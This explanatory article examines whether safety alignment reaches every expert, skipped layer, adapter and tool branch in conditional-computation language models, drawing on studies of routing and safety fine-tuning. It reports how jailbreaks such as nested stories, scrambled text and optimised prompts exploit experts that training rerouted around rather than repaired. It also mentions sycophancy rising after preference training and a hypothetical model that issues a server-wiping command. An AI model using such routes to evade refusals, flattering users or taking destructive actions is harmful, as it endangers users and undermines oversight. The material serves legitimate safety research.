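# Does alignment training reach every computational pathway a model can take?

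## What does it mean for training to reach a pathway?

Alignment training is the training that developers give a language model after pretraining so that it behaves safely and helpfully. Its most visible result is that the model refuses harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to build a pipe bomb. Many current models use only some of their weights on any one input, and the input determines which ones. In these models, a refusal comes from the weights that processed that request, in that wording, and the model might not have refused if other weights had processed it.

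Conditional computation is any design in which the input determines which parts of the system run. A pathway is the set of parts that run for a given input. Developers choose such designs mainly to save computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, or about 3%, to process each token (a word or a fragment of one).

### Alignment training and what precedes it

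Pretraining produces a base model by teaching a network to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Later training varies between developers, but the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the institute publishes all the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of this later training. Supervised fine-tuning makes the tokens of example answers more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. The Olmo team uses direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to human rankings and then trains the language model to score well on it. In Olmo's last stage, which is also reinforcement learning, the model writes several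 answers to a prompt, an automatic checker or a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Which pathways training reaches depends partly on who wrote the text the network processes. Supervised fine-tuning exercises the parts that process someone else's answer, while reinforcement learning exercises the parts the model uses to write its own. DeepSeek-AI's latest models also write their own answers in the final stage of training, where they learn from several specialist teacher models.

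The subject of the training text also matters. Of the 200,000 preference prompts for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, 11,881 (about 6%) come from safety datasets. The roughly 105,000 prompts for its reinforcement learning cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. With this mix, a part of the model that runs mostly on mathematics could go through all of alignment training and rarely process a harmful request.

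Such a part may keep its pre-alignment behaviour, meaning whatever the model did before alignment training, such as complying with a request it now refuses. But base models do not comply with everything. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, gave harmful requests to three of them and counted explicit refusals: 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B. On a different set of requests they also measured the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, and found 33% to 48%. (The two rates need not add up to 100%, since an answer can be neither a refusal nor any help.)

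Pretraining data can lower these figures further. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports on base models whose pretraining included regular reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) succeeded 9.9% of the time against the ordinary base model, and 2.9% and 1.0% of the time against two versions pretrained with reflections. A pathway that alignment training missed is therefore not necessarily unsafe.

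### Four kinds of conditional computation

The most common design in large open models is the mixture of experts (MoE). In an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, every token passes through a stack of layers, each with one feed-forward network. An MoE model replaces that network with many smaller ones in parallel, called experts, each identified by its layer and its position in that layer. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. Some models add shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router.

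*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) sets out the computation. In the slightly tidier notation of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the layer's output for token *t* is

$$h_t = u_t + \sum_{i=1}^{N_s} \mathrm{FFN}^{(s)}_i(u_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{N_r} g_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}^{(r)}_i(u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it arrives at the experts. The first sum runs over the $N_s$ shared experts and the second over the $N_r$ experts among which the router chooses. The weight $g_{i,t}$ equals the router's score for expert *i* if that score is among the *K* highest, and zero otherwise. Suppose a layer has four routed experts with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and *K* is 2. The layer then adds 0.5 times the output of one expert and 0.3 times that of another to whatever the shared experts contribute, and the remaining two experts do not run. (DeepSeek-V3 rescales the surviving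 weights, here to 0.625 and 0.375, so that they sum to one.)

A token's route is the sequence of experts it passes through across all the layers. The router selects experts for each token separately, so a single request takes many routes, and a paraphrase or translation takes others. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 61 layers, each with one shared expert and 384 routed ones, of which six run per token. In the first three layers, a fixed rule assigns experts by the token's identity alone, so only a change of wording can bring in different experts there. Shared experts are common but not universal. According to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the Qwen3-235B model has 128 experts per layer, selects eight and shares none.

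Early exit and layer skipping save computation by running fewer layers. Normally only the last layer's result goes to the output stage, which turns it into a prediction of the next token. An early exit sends an intermediate layer's result there instead and skips the later layers. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) examined what each layer of a 32-layer Llama model would have predicted while the model completed a short piece of Python code. On average, a token needed about 23 of the 32 layers. The word "range" was already the top prediction at layer 7, but another word replaced it somewhere between layers 22 and 26 before "range" became the top prediction again. Exiting while the other word was on top would have changed the output, and there is no guarantee that the model settles on the first word of a refusal any earlier.

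With layer skipping, a token can bypass individual layers and still pass through later ones. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) compared a Llama model with two layer-skipping systems and found unsafe-response rates of 8% for the Llama model and 42% and 31% for the layer-skipping systems. Those systems also contain routing components that the Llama model lacks, so the skipped layers may not account for the whole increase.

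An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour when switched on. The usual kind keeps a weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, a rank-16 adapter adds about 131,000, or 0.8%. A hospital might run one model with two adapters, one for clinical notes and one for billing, and switch between them according to the request. Both kinds of request would then use the same *W*, but with a different product *BA* added to it.

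A model takes a tool branch when it calls outside software instead of only answering in text. For example, a model asked about tomorrow's weather can answer from memory or query a forecasting service. To call a tool, a DeepSeek-V4 model writes a specially marked block with the tool's name and parameters. A program outside the model reads the block and runs the tool.

Routers, exit rules and adapter switches all select which weights the network uses. A tool branch selects what the surrounding system does, and the same weights may produce both the text and the tool call. A model that refuses to explain how to wipe a company's server might still issue the command that wipes it, even if training reached every expert it used. Training may have missed the situation in which the model issues the command, and counting the weights that training reached will not reveal that gap.

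### Coverage, from software testing

Programmers have long had to ask which parts of a system their tests exercise. Coverage is the share of a system's parts, or of their combinations, that a set of inputs exercises, and the standard versions of it differ in what they count. A program with two if-statements is enough to separate them:

```
d = 1
if a:
    d = 0
if b:
    d = 5
print(10 / d)
```

A test in which *a* and *b* are both true runs every line and prints 2. This completes statement coverage, the share of statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage instead counts the outcomes of each decision. The two *if* statements have four outcomes, true and false for each, and the first test covers two of them. A second test with both conditions false prints 10 and covers the other two, which completes branch coverage.

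Path coverage counts whole sequences of outcomes. There are four of these too, and the two tests have followed only two. If *a* is true and *b* is false, the program sets *d* to zero, never resets it, and crashes on the division. The tests ran every line and took every decision both ways, but they missed this fault because it occurs only with that combination of outcomes.

The same arithmetic holds for a toy MoE model with two layers, two experts in each, and one expert per layer for each token. Two tokens can use all four experts while taking only two of the four possible routes. Real models have far too many routes for any dataset to cover. Combinations of experts matter for much the same reason as in the program, because each expert's input depends on the earlier parts of the model. The analogy is looser in that an expert is a continuous function, so its output on one input is little guide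 to its output on another. Researchers have therefore proposed finer measures of coverage for neural networks.

Training coverage refers to the parts of a model that the alignment data exercises, and test coverage to the parts that the safety evaluation exercises. Developers often draw the data for both from similar collections of harmful prompts. If both sets miss the same parts of the model, it will score well on the evaluation even though the parts most likely to fail were never tested.

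### Used, changed, safe

"Training reached this pathway" can mean any of three things:

- the pathway ran during alignment training;
- alignment training changed its weights;
- the pathway now behaves safely.

People tend to slide from one to the next, and each step can fail.

Training can use an expert and still change it very little. In the layer formula, a routed expert affects the output only through its product with $g_{i,t}$, so the training signal for that expert's weights is scaled by the same factor. An expert outside the top *K* has a factor of zero and gets no training signal from the token, though side effects such as weight decay can still shrink its weights. An expert that runs with a factor of 0.05 gets a tenth of the signal it would get at 0.5, other things being equal.

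Developers can also design training so that parts of the model cannot change. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trains safety adapters only on the shared experts, which make up between 0.06% and 0.25% of the model's weights. The routed experts still run during this training, but their weights don't change.

In reinforcement learning, a pathway can run during training without changing. The Olmo 3 recipe compares each answer's reward with the average for all answers to the same prompt, and only the difference drives learning. Suppose a model is given a harmful request eight times and refuses each time, always earning the full reward. The differences are all zero, so no weights change. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups of answers for this reason. In this example, the pathway that produced the refusals didn't need to change.

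Training can change a model's weights without making it safer, and can make its behavior worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model through its stages of training. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement, in which it agrees with users to please them, more than doubled after preference training and stayed elevated through reinforcement learning. Sycophancy is a different failing from helping someone build a bomb, but the result is a reason not to assume that training improves whatever it changes.

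One experiment on harmful requests comes close to addressing the question about the pipe bomb. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OLMoE, a small MoE model with 64 experts in each layer. Under three kinds of jailbreak, the original model gave harmless answers between 10% and 47% of the time. Safety fine-tuning of all the weights raised this to 99% or 100%. The researchers then made the fine-tuned model read each prompt through the experts that the original model would have used, but let it choose its own experts while answering. Harmless answers fell to between 54% and 61%. These figures are still above the original ones, so training had improved the old routes somewhat, but much of the apparent gain came from sending the prompts to different experts.

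Forcing a network onto routes it would not normally take might do damage by itself. The same treatment caused a loss of only four to six percentage points in a second version of the model, in which Liang and colleagues had repaired selected experts while holding the routes fixed. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't quite rule it out, because the second version had been trained under fixed routes and the first had not.

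Safe behaviour can also occur where training changed nothing. The base models in Yu and colleagues' study refused some harmful requests before any alignment training. An expert that training did not change still receives input from attention layers and shared experts that training may have altered, so it can form part of a safe pathway.

The three claims also need different evidence. A log of which experts ran during training shows whether a pathway was used, and comparing the weights before and after training shows whether it changed. Checking whether it is safe still requires sending harmful requests down it and reading the answers. Researchers have to measure how far use leads to change and change leads to safety, and there is little reason to expect the same result for experts, skipped layers, adapters and tools.

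## How many pathways are there, and which ones does training touch?

DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an open model, has 27 MoE layers with 64 routed experts each, and the router picks six experts per layer for every token (Manzoni, 2026, *MoE-Sieve*). There are 74,974,368 ways to choose six experts from 64. A route consists of one such choice per layer, so there are 74,974,368²⁷, or about 4 × 10²¹², possible routes. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also picks six of 64 experts, but in 26 layers, which gives about 6 × 10²⁰⁴ routes. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a common test model for reinforcement learning, picks eight of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, according to *TopoEP* (2026). That gives 1.4 trillion possible selections per layer and about 3 × 10⁵⁸³ routes.

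Layer skipping allows fewer pathways. Li and Harris let a router run or skip each of the 32 layers of a Llama model separately for every token, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, patterns per token. FlexiDepth, which they compare with their own system, skips only within the last 16 layers, which cuts the number to 65,536. Early exit allows at most 32, one for each layer at which a token can leave. If several adapters can be on at once, their combinations multiply in the same way as patterns of skipped layers. Chains of tool calls have no fixed length, so the number of possible chains isn't fixed either.

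A token takes exactly one route, so a dataset cannot cover more routes than it has tokens. A trillion tokens would cover at most 10¹² of the 10²¹² routes in DeepSeek-MoE-16B. FlexiDepth has only 65,536 patterns for a single token, but two tokens in a row have 4.3 billion combined patterns, and an answer has hundreds of tokens.

These are upper limits. A router chooses experts according to the text, and many combinations may never occur for any text that a person would write. Estimating how many do occur is a statistical problem of its own. Either way, covering every path is out of reach, and developers need a weaker target. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B the options look like this:

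| What the data should cover | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Every routed expert | 1,728 |
| Every pair of experts in the same layer | 54,432 |
| Every pair of experts in neighbouring layers | 106,496 |
| Every selection of six experts, in every layer | about 2 billion |
| Every route | about 4 × 10²¹² |

An ordinary dataset could in principle cover the first three. Each token exercises 15 pairs in every layer and 36 pairs between each layer and the next. Software testers also often test only pairs of conditions, because many faults need just two conditions to coincide. Whether this is also true of refusal failures is an empirical question.

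### What a single token updates

Suppose the model is learning to predict the word "cannot" in a refusal from the training data. The loss is high if the model gives that word a low probability. Training works backwards from the loss and computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. These values form the gradient, and training uses them to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

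The attention layers, shared experts and selected experts all contributed to the prediction, so they receive a gradient. An expert that did not run receives none, because the layer formula multiplies its output by zero.

The router also receives a gradient, but a partial one. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, work it out for the form of routing that Qwen3 uses, in which the weights of the selected experts sum to one. If $z_j$ is the router's score for expert *j* and $S$ is the set of selected experts, then

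$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = g_j\Big(a_j - \sum_{e \in S} g_e\, a_e\Big) \quad \text{for } j \in S, \qquad 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $g_j$ is the expert's weight in the sum, and $a_j$ measures how strongly its output pushes the loss up. Suppose two experts run with weights of 0.625 and 0.375, and their values of $a$ are 1 and −1. The weighted average is 0.25, so the gradients are about 0.47 and −0.47. Training lowers the score of the first expert, which was making the prediction worse, and raises the score of the second. The other experts' scores don't change, and the router gets no feedback on whether a third expert would have been better than both.

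Some models, including DeepSeekMoE, turn the scores into probabilities across all the experts before selecting which ones to use. In these models, training slightly changes the scores of unselected experts, because raising one of those scores lowers the selected experts' weights. But the update still contains no information about what an unselected expert would have done with the token.

Every safety token therefore updates the attention layers and the shared experts, but it updates a routed expert only if the router selects that expert. If the router used its experts evenly, each routed expert in DeepSeek-MoE-16B would process 6 in 64 tokens, or about 9%. Changing the attention weights also changes the router's input, so training can send a harmful prompt to different experts without altering the ones that used to process it. This may partly explain why so much of the safety gain in Liang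 and colleagues' experiment came from rerouting.

Even a token that selects an expert may not train it. Supervised fine-tuning usually scores only the answer, not the user's request. Experts that process the request still receive a gradient in most layers, because the answer's tokens draw on the request through attention. In the last layer, however, an expert's output for a request token doesn't affect the answer unless that token is the request's final one. An expert there can therefore process tokens from thousands of harmful requests without receiving any gradient from them.

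Most exceptions to the rule that an idle expert stays unchanged have little to do with safety. One is weight decay, which has a tiny effect. Jin and colleagues' runs use a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of at most 0.000003. With AdamW, the usual optimiser, those settings would shrink an idle expert's weights by at most 0.03% over a thousand steps.

Many developers also add a load-balancing loss, which penalises the model for sending most tokens to a few experts. *OLMoE* (2024) defines it by multiplying the fraction of tokens each expert receives by the total probability the router gives that expert, and summing over the experts. Since the router gives every expert some probability, the gradient reaches the scores of idle experts too. This gradient changes how often the router picks them in future, but does not update those experts' weights.

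A few training methods go further. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes DenseMixer as approximating the updates that inactive experts would have received, but with a biased gradient. Li and Harris do something similar for layer skipping. During training they compute both the full layer and the shortcut around it, so the router gets feedback about the branch it did not take. The shortcut's weights are still updated only from the tokens that use it.

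### The chance of missing an expert

If the router picks an expert with probability *p* for each token, and tokens are independent, then the probability that *n* tokens of safety training all miss that expert is $(1-p)^n$. Over a million tokens, the router picks an expert with *p* = 10⁻⁵ ten times on average, and the chance that training misses it entirely is about 1 in 22,000. For an expert used a hundredth as often (*p* = 10⁻⁷), the average is 0.1 times, and the chance of a miss is about 90%.

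Ten visits in a million tokens is still very little training. He et al. point out that, in general, the expected number of updates is proportional to *p*, which means experts that are rarely used get fewer updates than others even when training does reach them.

Probabilities this low are normal for combinations of experts, though extreme for a single expert, which would receive 9% of tokens under even routing. If the layers of DeepSeek-MoE-16B chose experts independently and evenly, the probability that a token visits one particular expert in each of five layers would be about 7 in a million. With seven layers, the probability falls to about 6 in 100 million, and a million tokens would most likely never produce that combination.

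Real coverage is worse, however, because tokens are not independent. A million tokens might be 2,000 conversations of 500 tokens each. Suppose an expert specializes in one narrow subject, running 50 times in a conversation on that subject and never elsewhere. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the subject, the expert's average *p* is still 10⁻⁵. But the chance that all 2,000 conversations miss it is about 82%, compared with 0.005% if tokens were independent. Coverage therefore depends more on the number of different subjects than on the number of tokens.

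Measurements suggest that this kind of clustering is common. Manzoni ran ten datasets through OLMoE and compared the 16 busiest experts in each layer. Two sets of programming problems shared roughly 14 or 15 of the 16, while one of those sets and a sample of Wikipedia text shared fewer than four. A random tenth of a dataset had nearly the same busiest experts as the whole, so adding more text of the same kind would mostly use the same experts. Language also affects which experts are used. *Patterns behind Chaos* (2025) reports that, in one layer of Llama 4, questions in another language used five or six experts most across subjects, and only two of those were among the most used for English.

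Position within the response can matter too. *RTAQ* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that in several reasoning models, about 2% of the experts run at most of the points where the model is about to stop reasoning and answer. Each response has only one such point. The opening of a refusal is just as rare, since 2,000 conversations contain only 2,000 openings, however many tokens follow them.

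### Measured use of experts

Published measurements mostly use task data such as mathematics and code, so they are an imperfect guide to alignment training. Manzoni's cover three models, averaged over ten datasets:

| Model | Shared experts per layer | Routed experts with less than half the even share | Work done by the busiest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 2 | 11.0% | 42.6% |
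| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4 | 5.2% | 37.4% |

Manzoni suggests that shared experts handle the general work, leaving the rest more evenly spread. The pattern is consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because there are only three models and they also differ in other ways. The "less than half" threshold also includes experts that are used often. An even share in OLMoE is 12.5% of tokens, so an expert just under half of that would still process about 60,000 tokens in a million. The table therefore shows that use is uneven, but it doesn't show that training misses these experts altogether.

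Expert use is also uneven on data from actual post-training. *TopoEP* reports that when Qwen3-30B-A3B was run on DAPO-Math, a set of problems for reinforcement learning, a few experts in most layers received several times the even share of tokens, while some others received few or none. On average, only 15.9% of the eight busiest experts changed from one small batch to the next. *XPERT* (2026) plots OLMoE's expert use on Tulu (a collection of instruction-tuning data), program code and scientific papers, and several experts are heavily used on all three. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety-related queries use a narrower set of experts than general queries do.

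Researchers who compress models face the same gap. They pass sample text through a model to decide how to round each expert's weights, so they have no data for an expert that no token reaches. In a small test, *QuantaSpike* (2026) found that a more diverse sample left far fewer experts without data, yet the compressed model predicted text no better. However, average performance on ordinary text is a poor way to detect problems in experts that such text rarely uses.

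Rarely used experts matter for performance. In a study by He and colleagues, removing the least relevant quarter of the experts from two models reduced performance by more than 10%. But fine-tuning can often leave them out. When Manzoni trained adapters on only the busiest quarter of the routed experts in each layer, average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy from training adapters on all of them. This also cut the number of trained weights by 70% or more, which gives developers a good reason to do it. The loss is negligible for a mathematics task because mathematics seldom uses the untrained experts, but an attacker's prompt might use them more.

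Load balancing spreads work more evenly across experts, though not in the way that safety training would need. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) trained DeepSeek-V2-Lite with and without a balancing loss. The busiest expert received about 3.5 times the average load with the loss and about 7 times without it. Another method avoids the extra gradient from a balancing loss by adding a small bias to each expert's score, raising it for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones. In one run in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), this brought the busiest expert to within about 4% of the average load. DeepSeek-V3 combines such a bias with a very weak balancing loss, as *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) notes.

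These figures don't measure coverage, which depends on the least busy experts, because they describe the busiest one. *GatePro* (2025) comes closer by counting the experts that receive no tokens in a pretraining step. In the shallow layers of its test model, that number usually fell to nearly zero within 4,000 steps, and deeper layers took longer.

Even perfect balance would not guarantee that safety data reaches every expert. For example, if a batch is half program code and half conversation, two of a layer's four experts could process only code and the other two only conversation. Each could handle exactly a quarter of the load, but the two code experts would never process a harmful request made in conversation. Balance may also not last after training. *A Replicate-and-Quantize Strategy for Plug-and-Play Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that loads often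 become uneven in use, when models receive different text.

Manzoni finds that expert use looks four to five times more even across a whole model than within a layer, and attributes this to the balancing loss. But the whole-model figure adds together experts that share a position number in different layers, even though they are separate networks. If each layer were uneven independently of the others, adding up 16, 24 or 27 layers would divide the relative differences by the square root of the number of layers, which is 4.0, 4.9 or 5.2. The measured ratios are 4.0, 4.9 and 4.9. Adding up layers therefore explains nearly all of the effect, and only the figures within a layer are relevant to coverage.

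### Generating with some experts and training others

In reinforcement learning, the experts used to generate an answer can differ from the experts updated on it. Developers usually generate answers with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently. This has little effect in an ordinary model. In an MoE model that runs the eight highest-scoring experts, the eighth and ninth may have almost the same score, and then a rounding error decides which one runs.

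In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one engine and then passed the same text through the other. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, but because each token passes through 48 routers, 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer.

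Their remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records which experts ran during generation and makes the training engine use the same ones. The router still recalculates how much weight each expert gets, so it can keep learning. In experiments with one update per batch of answers, three of the four runs without replay collapsed between steps 60 and 105, while none of the four with replay collapsed in 180 steps. Replay slowed training by 3.45%.

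Routes also shift because the weights change while training goes through a batch. The Qwen team usually splits a batch of answers into several parts and updates the model after each one. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that after each update, roughly 10% of the experts that the same answer activates are different. This matches the figure for the two engines only by coincidence. The team's earlier solution also replayed stored routes, but they came from the training engine before the update, so it didn't correct for differences between the engines.

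Their newer algorithm, GSPO, leaves the routes alone and makes learning less sensitive to them. Reinforcement learning commonly compares the probability of each token under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote it, and a changed route can throw this ratio off. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

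The fraction compares the probability of the whole answer *y* to the prompt *x* under the two models, and |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens. If one token in a 10,000-token answer becomes ten times as probable and the rest stay the same, that token's ratio is 10, while GSPO's ratio for the answer is 1.00023. Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.0004, so the answer still counts in full. Training was stable without replay, and Qwen used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

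Replay updates the experts used to generate the answer, while GSPO updates the experts that the current model would use for it, which are more relevant to how the model will behave next. Jin and colleagues object to replay because an expert that the current router selects but the old route excludes gets no gradient. They instead discard the 8% of answers whose expert use differs most between generation and training. With generation and training running in parallel, this method scored 4.5 points higher than replay on two mathematics competitions and slightly lower on logic puzzles. As a compromise, *PR2* (2026) predicts the updated routes and replays those.

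The evidence that replay is necessary is mixed. *Relax* (2026) tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B in two software systems. Replay reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38%, but rewards rose along the same curve with and without it. It added 1.9% to the time per step in one system and 32% in the other. Routing is also only part of the problem. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, find that routing greatly amplifies the largest discrepancies between the engines, on top of ordinary rounding error. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a software framework for this kind of training, turns replay on in several of its MoE recipes but leaves it off in its reference run for GLM-5.2.

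All of these experiments concern mathematics, logic or programming, but the same thing would happen to a refusal. The effect on individual experts is probably small, because swaps occur mostly between experts with nearly equal scores, and an expert that just misses selection on one token will be selected on another. The effect on whole routes is large, because without replay almost no token is trained along the exact route that produced it. A developer who wants to know which experts safety training updated should therefore log the routes in the training engine or, if replay was on, in the inference engine.

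## Does safety training change every expert in a mixture-of-experts model?

A routing log shows which experts ran during safety training, but not how much they changed. The changes can be very small. *Sonar-MoE* (2026), a paper on saving memory when training MoE models, found that after 2,000 training steps, most of OLMoE's weights still had exactly their pretrained values.

The cause is rounding. The run stored its weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format in which values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. An update smaller than half that gap is lost. A step of 0.000003, the highest learning rate in Jin and colleagues' runs, would be about 20 times too small to change such a weight. Many training programs avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights. Even without that copy, some of an expert's weights do change, which can change its behaviour, so counting unchanged weights is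 a poor way to find experts that training missed.

Training also changes the routers, sometimes more than the experts. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) tracked both during reinforcement learning of an audio model with 128 experts per layer. In the first layer, the experts changed nearly four times as much as the router, but by layer 45 the router changed about three times as much as the experts. A study by He and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning also changes routes substantially, so a model adapts partly by sending tokens to different experts. Neither study concerns safety, but the mechanism is not specific to audio or to ordinary instructions.

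Some developers leave the routers out of safety training. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) notes that popular training software often omits router training or load balancing after pretraining. Freezing the routers makes rerouting harder but doesn't prevent it, because updated attention weights still change the routers' inputs.

### A shortcut through the router

Safety training rewards a refusal regardless of which weights produce it. Suppose a jailbroken prompt passes through an expert whose output favours compliance. Training can lower the loss by changing that expert, or by changing the router or the attention layers before it so that the prompt goes to another expert that already favours refusal. Liang and colleagues call this rerouting an alignment shortcut and hypothesize that it accounts for much of the gain from ordinary safety fine-tuning. The first expert would then keep its old behaviour,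 and a new jailbreak could route prompts to it again.

Routing alone can make a model much safer, at least in a system built for the purpose. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, trained 18 adapters on harmful answers only, one for each category of harm. They then froze the adapters and used 800 safe answers to train routers that combine two adapters at each layer. The underlying model, Mistral-7B, gave safe answers 17% of the time, and the combined system did so 91% of the time. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B directly on the same 800 answers barely changed its safety.

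This result goes further than the shortcut hypothesis requires, because none of the adapters had learned to be safe. It also makes "safe expert" a rather imprecise term, since an expert's contribution depends on what runs alongside it. But Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained only the routers at that stage. When every weight can change, training might repair the experts instead of changing the routing, and it would take a different experiment to find out which happens.

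### Restoring the original routes

Liang and colleagues tested this in the OLMoE experiment from the first section, in which the fine-tuned model reads jailbroken prompts through the original model's experts. If fine-tuning repaired those experts, the model should still refuse. They produced the second version of the model with their own repair method, RASA. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judging model rated harmless.

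| Type of jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, old routes | RASA | RASA, old routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Request nested in a story | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

On the old routes, the fully fine-tuned model kept 27% of its improvement for scrambled text, 41% for persuasive rewriting and 49% for nested stories. Liang and colleagues accept that this shows some repair of the experts. But the remaining safety could also come from the attention layers, which fine-tuning had changed and the test left in place, or from the experts the model could choose freely while answering. The 54% to 61% figures don't measure how far training repaired the experts.

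Forcing the model onto its old routes might itself do damage, since the fine-tuned attention layers feed the old experts unfamiliar inputs. RASA's small losses are weaker evidence against this than they look, because RASA hardly changed the routes. Liang and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. On jailbroken prompts it was 0.022 to 0.054 after full fine-tuning and 0.004 to 0.006 after RASA, so forcing the RASA model onto the old routes disturbed it much less. A better control would force the fully fine-tuned model onto routes that differ just as much from its own but are unrelated to jailbreaks.

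Another measurement only partly fits the hypothesis. Liang and colleagues call experts "safety-critical" if they run more often on successful jailbreaks than on plain versions of the same requests. Full fine-tuning reduced the use of these experts on jailbroken prompts by 15% to 18%, and RASA reduced it by 5% to 7%. Jailbroken prompts therefore still reached these experts more than four-fifths as often after full fine-tuning as before, which is far from a bypass. A shift of this size could still matter if it affected the few tokens that decide whether the model refuses.

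The fine-tuning was also unusual in how much it damaged the model's ordinary behavior. In a set of experiments whose harmlessness scores match those above, full fine-tuning on nested stories raised OLMoE's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-sounding questions from 17% to 100%. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, from 38% to zero. Training on the other two jailbreaks raised the refusal rate to 72% and 74%. A developer would not release such a model, and would normally mix enough ordinary requests into the training data to prevent this. Training on a normal mixture may cause less rerouting, or a different kind.

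Two further results support Liang and colleagues. In Mixtral-8x7B, whose layers have only eight experts each, restoring the old routes after full fine-tuning again cut harmlessness by about 40 percentage points. Liang and colleagues also tested OLMoE with prompts optimised by a search procedure to get around the safety training. These prompts succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. The model chose its own routes in this test, so forced routing can't explain the 60%. The result shows that full fine-tuning left a weakness that ordinary jailbreaks had not revealed, though it doesn't show that rerouting was the reason.

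These results make it likely that a good part of full fine-tuning's effect came from new routes, but the size of that part is much less certain than the fall from 99% or 100% suggests.

### How RASA repairs experts

RASA starts with pairs of prompts. One is a plain harmful request that the model refuses, called the anchor, and the other is a jailbroken version that the model answers. Liang and colleagues check both responses again in every round of training and discard pairs that no longer fit. For expert *e* in layer *l*, they then compute

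$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active}_{l,e} \mid B_{\text{adv}}) - P(\text{active}_{l,e} \mid B_{\text{anchor}})$$

where $B_{\text{adv}}$ is the batch of jailbroken prompts and $B_{\text{anchor}}$ the batch of anchors. An expert that processes 30% of the tokens in the jailbroken prompts and 10% of those in the anchors scores 0.2. Experts above a threshold count as safety-critical for that batch.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the routers and all the other experts stay frozen, and the selected experts learn to refuse the jailbroken prompts. The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning:

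$$L_{\text{expert}} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\, \Theta_{\text{crit}}, \Phi)$$

Here *x* is a jailbroken prompt, *y* is a refusal, $\Theta_{\text{crit}}$ is the set of weights in the selected experts, and $\Phi$ is the set of weights in the routers. Since $\Phi$ is fixed, training can't lower this loss by changing the routers. A second language model writes the refusals in varied wording so that the experts don't just learn one phrase.

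In the second phase the experts stay frozen and the routers learn. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{anchor}} \,\|\, \bar p^{(l)}_{\text{adv}}(\Phi)\big)$$

where *L* is the number of layers and each $\bar p^{(l)}$ is the average of the router's probabilities in layer *l* over a batch. The anchor's average is held constant as a target, and training moves the average for jailbroken prompts towards it. The purpose is to stop an unusual wording from sending a request to experts that the first phase didn't repair. Updating the experts can also make harmless requests drift towards them, and Liang and colleagues expect the second phase to limit that. Three rounds of both phases took about four minutes each on OLMoE with four H100 processors.

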